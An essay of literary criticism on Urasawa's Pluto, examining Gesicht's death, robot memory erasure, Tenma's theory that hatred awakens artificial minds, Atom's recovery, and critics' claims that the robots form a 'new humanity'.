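Gesicht traces Pluto to the Netherlands and overpowers him. By then he knows that the mind inside belongs to Sahad, the gentle gardener. His superior, Becker, orders him to destroy Pluto, but Gesicht refuses. The Review Geek reports that he then tries to resign, and Becker tells him that a robot has no choice but to serve. Becker also refuses to give him a year's leave. Good OK Bad finds in *Pluto* the old problem of how people who believe in liberty can keep sentient beings as property. This conversation is a good example, because Gesicht has legal rights, a wife and holiday plans but isn't allowed to quit.

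Gesicht releases Pluto in exchange for Hoffman, whom Abullah's side has taken hostage. But he had already refused to kill Pluto before anyone offered the exchange, so the hostage-taking doesn't explain his refusal.

Comic Pusher reads Gesicht's refusal to destroy Sahad as his redemption, because he overcomes both his hatred and his programming. His superiors are baffled that a robot who once killed a man won't destroy a robot. But Urasawa makes both acts depend on Gesicht's ability to break rules. A robot without that ability would have arrested Haas, and it would also have destroyed Sahad when Becker told it to. Gesicht's mercy leads to Epsilon's death, because Pluto survives to kill him.

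Gesicht phones Helena and says he has finished the case and has plenty of free time. He suggests they take their trip to Japan and adopt a child. Soon afterwards, in Amsterdam, he buys her flowers and runs into Ali, a robot boy he had met in Persia. Ali reminds him of his son. While Gesicht is absorbed in the memory, Ali shoots him with a cluster cannon. Anime Rants notes that even after the shot, Gesicht reaches out to the boy with love.

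Burnham says that Abullah sent Ali. TV Tropes says that Ali had been hacked by Dr. Roosevelt, the Thracian supercomputer that speaks through a teddy bear. The second account is more likely, because earlier in the same episode the bear says it knows a way to kill Gesicht.

The plot closely supports Gesicht's last thought, that nothing comes of hatred, though the line sounds trite on its own. Haas was already surrendering, so arresting him would have saved as many children as killing him did. The killing gave Adolf a reason to go after Gesicht, which set KR against Adolf and put Gesicht in front of the first cannon. That blast weakened the alloy of his body, which is probably why Ali's shot could kill him.

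### Forgetting and deleting

Hoffman's laboratory is the setting for a remark that applies to nearly every robot in the story. Humans can forget bitter memories, a scientist tells Gesicht, and couldn't live otherwise, but a robot's memories stay clear indefinitely. "Erasure is the only option open to them." (Baba, who quotes this, also writes that the robots' memories fade with time. He hadn't seen the end of the series, and may have taken the effects of tampering for ordinary forgetting.)

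This is a serious argument for erasure, because human grief fades with time, while a robot veteran can relive a battle years later as sharply as on the day. Yet the robots who are offered erasure turn it down. In the first chapter, Gesicht has to tell a robot that a criminal has smashed her husband, a police robot named Robby. She recalls a little boy who cried for days when his dog died, and says she now understands how he felt. Gesicht offers to erase part of her data, but she declines. Later he brings her Robby's memory chip, and she asks him to install it in her. Her choice to remember also helps the police, because the chip shows a figure flying near the scene of one of the murders.

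After Gesicht's death, Hoffman makes Helena the same offer. She doesn't want to lose "a single memory of him".

The deletion they refuse is not quite the same as human forgetting. When a widow forgets in the human way, her pain dulls but she still remembers her husband, whereas deletion removes her memory of him along with the pain. Gesicht's case is worse, because Europol didn't ask him. It deleted his memory of his son along with his guilt, leaving him with nightmares he couldn't interpret and no way to mourn the boy or answer for the killing. When he finally asks Schelling why he wasn't punished, Schelling won't explain.

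Still, Urasawa makes the case against erasing memories a little easy by testing it mostly on happy marriages. According to TV Tropes, three robots shared Brau's memories and then destroyed themselves in horror. It is hard to see what they would have lost if that memory had been deleted.

### The last two volumes

Fischer's main complaint about *Pluto* is that it loses momentum after Gesicht dies and never recovers, because he found the detective so compelling. He felt a similar decline in the manga *Death Note*. *Pluto* surely slows partly because Gesicht has solved most of the mystery by then. He has identified Pluto and found the father behind him, so the rest of the story is mostly about preventing a catastrophe.

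The usual defence of Gesicht's death is that the plot needs it. Helena gives his memory chip to Tenma, who uses it to wake Atom, and Gesicht's last thought then helps to end the fighting. A living Gesicht could have lent Atom the chip, as he had once before over ice cream, but it wouldn't have contained the moment in Amsterdam when a child who looked like his son shot him and he didn't hate the child for it.

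## Abullah and Atom: minds awakened by hatred

Tenma put Gesicht's memory chip into Atom because of a theory he had about artificial minds. He had formed it while working on an earlier robot, which he meant to be perfect but which wouldn't wake up.

Tenma had filled this robot's brain with the personalities of everyone on Earth, six billion in the manga and, according to SF Encyclopedia, 9.9 billion in the anime. The robot was supposed to become one of these people, but it chose none of them. The graphic novel guide The Slings and Arrows, reviewing the seventh volume, describes a vast array of faces, each insisting that the robot should choose it. "It was TOO complex," Tenma says, and he guesses that simulating all six billion would take forever.

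Tenma's solution is to destroy the balance by adding an extreme emotion, such as anger, sadness or hatred. Some personalities will fit that emotion better than others, so the robot can stop comparing them and become a particular person. Two chapter titles follow the same reasoning. Act 38 is "The Chaos of Six Billion". Act 48 is "Six Billion Personalities" in English, but its Japanese title refers to a bias among the six billion, which is what Tenma wants to add.

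This is fairly sensible engineering, because a mind with no preferences has no reason to choose one action over another. But Tenma goes much further. Tropedia, a fan wiki, quotes him telling Ochanomizu that failure, frustration and "seething hatred" foster true artificial intelligence, and that "perfection is in the mind that makes mistakes". Loveridge thinks this is why Brau 1589's mind counts as perfect even though he killed a human. SF Encyclopedia compares the idea with a remark in the 1963 television series that Atom can't be considered human because he is incapable of evil.

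Tenma's larger claim, that hatred makes a mind more complete, doesn't follow from the engineering. Any strong preference would unbalance the six billion, including a passion for butterflies, and Tenma's own list includes sadness. The nearest he comes to a separate argument for hatred is that humans hate, so a faithful copy of a human must hate too. The same reasoning would require a robot to procrastinate, which nobody in *Pluto* thinks is necessary.

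### Dinner with Tenma

In Tezuka's first Atom story, the robot boy disappoints his father, Tenma, by preferring geometric cubes to flowers. Urasawa reverses this in a dinner scene that The Comics Journal describes, where Tenma holds Atom's interest in butterflies against him. Soon after coming to life, Atom tells Tenma that he has cleaned his room and seen a picture of a butterfly called a Zephyrus, and he enjoys his food. Tobio, Tenma's dead son, never cleaned his room, had no interest in butterflies and didn't like that dish. Tenma goes on cutting his meat. He used to scold Tobio severely and believes the boy hated him, so he thinks a true copy of Tobio would hate him too.

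Loveridge calls Tenma's standard "twisted" because it makes Atom a failure for being unable to hate. She adds that Atom hasn't suffered as Tenma, Gesicht and the others have. That seems unfair to Atom. His father rejects him over dinner and then gets rid of him, which gives Atom good grounds for hatred, but he doesn't develop any.

Comic Pusher (2013) suggests that Tenma's theory may come from his own experience, because he built Atom out of anger and grief. This is plausible, since Tenma thinks his son hated him and so has a motive to believe that hatred is the mark of a first-rate mind.

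### Abullah wakes

At first Tenma was afraid to try his own solution because he thought the robot might run out of control. He spoke of "the birth of a Demon". The Slings and Arrows compares the sleeping robot to Oppenheimer's atomic bomb, a weapon that changes everything simply by existing, and credits Tenma for his restraint.

Tenma's restraint didn't last. In The Review Geek's account of the anime, two robots came to him during the war and told him that the Persian scientist Abullah had died in a bombing. They showed him Abullah's final message and gave him a memory chip that held part of Abullah's brain, which Abullah had wanted him to install in the perfect robot. Tenma installed it while the bombing made his equipment malfunction.

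Summaries disagree about who made this robot. SF Encyclopedia says the two scientists built it together, because Abullah needed the most advanced mind possible to help him with Bora. Burnham credits both men in his plot summary but only Tenma in his list of characters. The Review Geek and Comic Pusher describe it as Tenma's creation. Tenma most likely built it for Abullah, since Lost in Anime also says he was working on commission. There is less doubt about who woke it, since Tenma inserts the chip in every account that describes that step.

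The robot wakes with Abullah's hatred of the people who killed his family, and believes he is Abullah. He sees that much of his body is mechanical but attributes this to his injuries. According to Tropedia, he acts on this belief so convincingly that police scanners register him as human even when he leaps between skyscrapers.

Abullah also developed a second personality, Goji, supposedly another brilliant scientist. He made Pluto as Abullah and Bora as Goji. SF Encyclopedia and Tropedia instead use the name Goji for the sleeping robot, which makes Abullah the false identity. In Tezuka's story, Abullah and Goji are two names for one robot, and Urasawa turns the alias into a second personality. Tropedia traces part of the character to another *Astro Boy* story, about a robot whose creator raised him to believe he was human.

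Abullah put his gentle son Sahad into a killing machine and promised King Darius that all seven great robots would die. He can hardly be free of hatred, although Lost in Anime describes his other half, Goji, as the one that is pure hatred.

Tenma meant the extreme emotion to cure the robot of having too many possible selves. It woke him, as Tenma predicted, but left him with at least two selves instead of a single stable one. When Tenma finally tells him what he is, he starts to malfunction and changes his appearance from one robot to another, including Gesicht and Epsilon, before ending up as a clay figure.

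### Lying to oneself

Abullah wants Tenma's help moving his brain into Bora, so he has Tenma knocked out in a taxi and taken prisoner. Tenma tells him the truth, that Abullah is a robot and Goji doesn't exist. He adds that the most advanced artificial intelligence can lie to others and to itself. Comic Pusher likewise treats lying as a human trait that robots acquire as they advance, and considers Abullah so completely human that he doesn't know he is a robot.

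Abullah may just be mistaken rather than lying to himself, since self-deception would require some part of him to know better. The chip gave him a man's memories, including the loss of his family in the war, and injuries would reasonably explain a mechanical body. Nobody accuses Gesicht of self-deception, though he was equally wrong about his holiday in Spain.

The two robots respond very differently to evidence that they are wrong about themselves, though. Gesicht notices one odd record at a travel agency and keeps investigating until he learns that he is a murderer. Abullah is one of the best roboticists in the world, but he seems never to have examined his own head, and when Tenma explains that he is a robot, he refuses to believe it. His other self, Goji, also suggests that he is avoiding the truth, because someone with nothing to hide from himself would have less need of a second self.

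It is hard to see why self-deception should be an achievement, even if it is very human. A mind that can't find out what it is has a serious fault, and here the fault is dangerous, because Abullah doesn't stop to reconsider whose revenge he is taking. Tenma even mentions that Abullah's mind has been moving between robot bodies all along and doesn't need a surgeon, and Abullah then loads himself into Bora.

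Atom can lie too, and he does it out of kindness. After waking, he visits Gesicht's widow Helena, who suspects that some of her memories are missing. He tells her that robots can't lie, which is itself a lie, and doesn't tell her about her dead son. In Lost in Anime's view, he is protecting her as Gesicht would have wanted. But Helena had already refused to give up any memory of her husband, and Europol took her memories of her son without asking. Although Atom means well, he is helping Europol keep its secret from the person with the best right to know it. According to The Review Geek, she can tell that he lied.

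### Atom wakes

Atom had been unconscious since Pluto defeated him midway through the story. Ochanomizu's repairs didn't wake him. Tenma said he had come only to say goodbye, but then worked on Atom for 18 hours. By the end, Atom's brain was in perfect order, but he still didn't wake. Anime Rants likens his state to a willful coma, because Tenma suspects that Atom has learned something he can't bear to process. According to Comic Pusher, he is in the same "formless balance" as the perfect robot before it received Abullah's chip.

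Tenma prescribes the same treatment for both robots, although their conditions are quite different. The perfect robot had never been a particular person, whereas Atom was already a boy with a sister, a school and a favourite dessert.

Ochanomizu is afraid because Tenma has warned him that Atom could come back as a monster. He must either risk that or lose the boy. In the end, Tenma gives Atom the data from Gesicht's final moments and disappears, leaving Ochanomizu to work out what he has done.

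Atom seems dangerous when he first wakes. He covers the walls of his room with the formula for an antiproton bomb, a weapon that could destroy the Earth, and then smashes his way out. Ochanomizu fears that Gesicht died full of hatred and that Atom is now full of it too. He goes looking for Atom and finds him picking up a snail.

Atom has picked up a snail before. Early in the manga, Gesicht recognizes him among a group of schoolchildren because he stops to examine a snail on the pavement and moves it to a bush. In a conversation that Park quotes, Gesicht later asks whether Atom felt anything or had merely identified "a pulmonate gastropod mollusk". This time, according to Anime Rants, Atom almost crushes the snail. While he holds it, he relives Gesicht's memories of finding his son, watching him walk and losing him. He then reaches Gesicht's last thought, that nothing comes of hatred. He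 puts the snail down and tells Ochanomizu that he is all right now.

### What woke him

Atom's recovery is a poor test of whether hatred was necessary, although it looks like a second success for Tenma. Gesicht's chip held love as well as hatred, and Anime Rants describes his final memories as love for Helena and for the child who had just shot him. Comic Pusher adds that Epsilon's sadness at his own death flooded into Atom. The chapter before "The Great Awakening" has a Japanese title that means roughly "the awakening of sorrow". Atom therefore received at least three strong emotions close together, and Tenma can't know which of them woke him.

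The hatred was certainly real. Atom later tells Brau 1589 that he wrote out the formula when he had succumbed to the world's hatred, and Comic Pusher points out that Abullah's hatred produced the same bomb in Bora. But Tenma's theory leaves out how the donor had dealt with his hatred. Abullah the man died hating, and the robot continued to hate. Gesicht had killed out of hatred, regretted it and spared Pluto, and Atom inherited all of that.

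Upbringing may matter as much as the chip. The perfect robot woke in the middle of a war with no past except a dead man's, whereas Ochanomizu had cared for Atom for years before he woke and was there to hug him afterwards. Lost in Anime relates this difference to responsibility, because Tenma creates minds and leaves, while Ochanomizu stays to deal with the consequences.

The theory fits the other robots less well. Uran, Atom's sister, can sense sadness, and while she is grieving for him she follows it from one stranger to the next. She rescues an abandoned kitten, then finds a bullied boy who means to jump from an overpass. She tells him that a net would catch him and gives him the kitten to look after. She follows the deepest sadness to a cemetery, where Tenma has been mourning. Uran comes to feel grief and sympathy as strongly as anyone in the story without hating anybody.

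Epsilon fought Pluto, felt the other robots die, and still told a UN tribunal, "I cannot think of him as my enemy." The first robot widow Gesicht meets understood a child's grief through her own. After handing over her husband's chip, Helena says she doesn't know what to do with her sorrow, and Tenma holds her while she cries. In that scene, he seems to understand that a robot's grief can be real without hatred.

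Tenma might reply that lesser robots can manage sympathy and only the greatest minds need hatred. Epsilon, one of the seven most advanced robots in the world, is an awkward case for this reply, as is Atom before the transplant. Atom tells Gesicht over ice cream that he pretended to enjoy food for a long time before he understood what "delicious" means. ArtReview quotes a remark of Tenma's that fits this: "What starts as imitation soon becomes real." This explains the robots much better than his theory about hatred does, and it covers more of them.

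*Pinoy Humanist Watches*, an essay from the humanist organization HAPI, reverses Tenma's order of events and argues that the robots inherited hatred because they were capable of love. This is true of Gesicht, who lost a son, Hercules, who lost a friend, and the original Abullah, who lost nearly everyone. Their hatred shows that their minds were already complete enough to love someone. Brau 1589 is the exception because nobody knows whether he ever loved anyone.

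### The last fight

Bora, which carries Abullah's mind, heads for the magma beneath Eden National Park, a fictional version of Yellowstone. The teddy bear expects a tenth of humanity to survive the eruption. Tenma doubts that Atom is strong enough to stop it, but Ochanomizu thinks there is still a chance.

Atom has to get past Pluto first. Atom tears Pluto apart while thinking of the dead robots, and is close to killing him when he remembers what Gesicht said about hatred. He stops, and both robots begin to cry. That night they watch the shooting stars. By then Pluto is more or less Sahad again. Pluto is a stricter test for Atom than the harmless snail was, because Pluto has destroyed his friends.

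Atom goes down to Bora and tries to reason with Abullah, as Tezuka's Atom reasoned with Pluto at a volcano, but Abullah won't listen. Sahad follows and shields Atom from the heat. Atom sends Sahad the plans for the antiproton bomb, so that the formula he wrote in his worst moment may be of some use. Sahad asks Atom to tell Uran how much he enjoyed making pictures with her, then throws him clear.

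Burnham says that the two robots try to disarm the bomb and fail, and that Pluto then freezes the exploding crater. The Review Geek says that Pluto destroys Bora and himself using the Peltier effect, in which an electric current moves heat from one side of a junction to the other, as in small portable fridges. The Comics Journal describes a pillar of ice. In each account, Sahad saves most of humanity and dies doing it.

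He also kills what is left of his father. Comic Pusher thinks memories of beauty redeem Sahad, but admits that resentment of Abullah partly drives him. Afterwards Atom asks Ochanomizu whether there will ever be a world without hatred. Ochanomizu thinks it might be possible, but he isn't sure.

### A new humanity

Comic Pusher sees the robots of *Pluto* as a "new humanity". It argues that they began by mimicking human emotions and now really have them, and that humanity will become a mixture of humans and robots. Park adopts the phrase and argues that Gesicht's love and forgiveness show that artificial intelligence is already superior to humans, ethically as well as physically, and that a post-human age has begun.

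Gesicht protects the family of a man who wants to kill him and refuses an order to destroy Pluto, and few of the humans in *Pluto* behave as well. SF Encyclopedia also describes the robots as more human than most of the people. But Gesicht had earlier shot an unarmed man who was surrendering. His mercy is impressive largely because he had to learn it. He is a good person who once did something terrible, as some humans are.

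Park also says Pluto kills Gesicht, but the killer is Ali, a robot child acting on somebody else's behalf. This matters because Park argues that robots are now the better species, so he has to account for the ones that kill Gesicht, plan the eruption and want humanity gone. Abullah, who has the most advanced mind Tenma ever made, is among the worst people in the story.

Some characters in *Pluto* also believe that robots should replace humans. Darius tells a military court that man is God's failure and that a new species, the robot, must take his place. Park quotes this speech as significant. Dr. Roosevelt agrees with Darius and tries to bring about the post-human age by killing nearly everyone. It would be odd for Urasawa to give his own conclusion to these two characters. Gesicht learns part of what he knows about love from a human, the father of a boy he rescued. He and Helena later tell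 their son what the father said about never letting a child go.

### The producer on real AI

Masao Maruyama, the anime's producer, had worked with Tezuka. In 2023 he told Kotaku that Tezuka and Urasawa had seen ahead and that the times had finally caught up with them. When asked about AI in animation, he said it would be very convenient if people used it properly. But he also felt "the sense of crisis or danger", because AI might come to dominate humans. His fear is closer to Dr. Roosevelt than to Tenma's theory, since a machine could take over without hating anyone.
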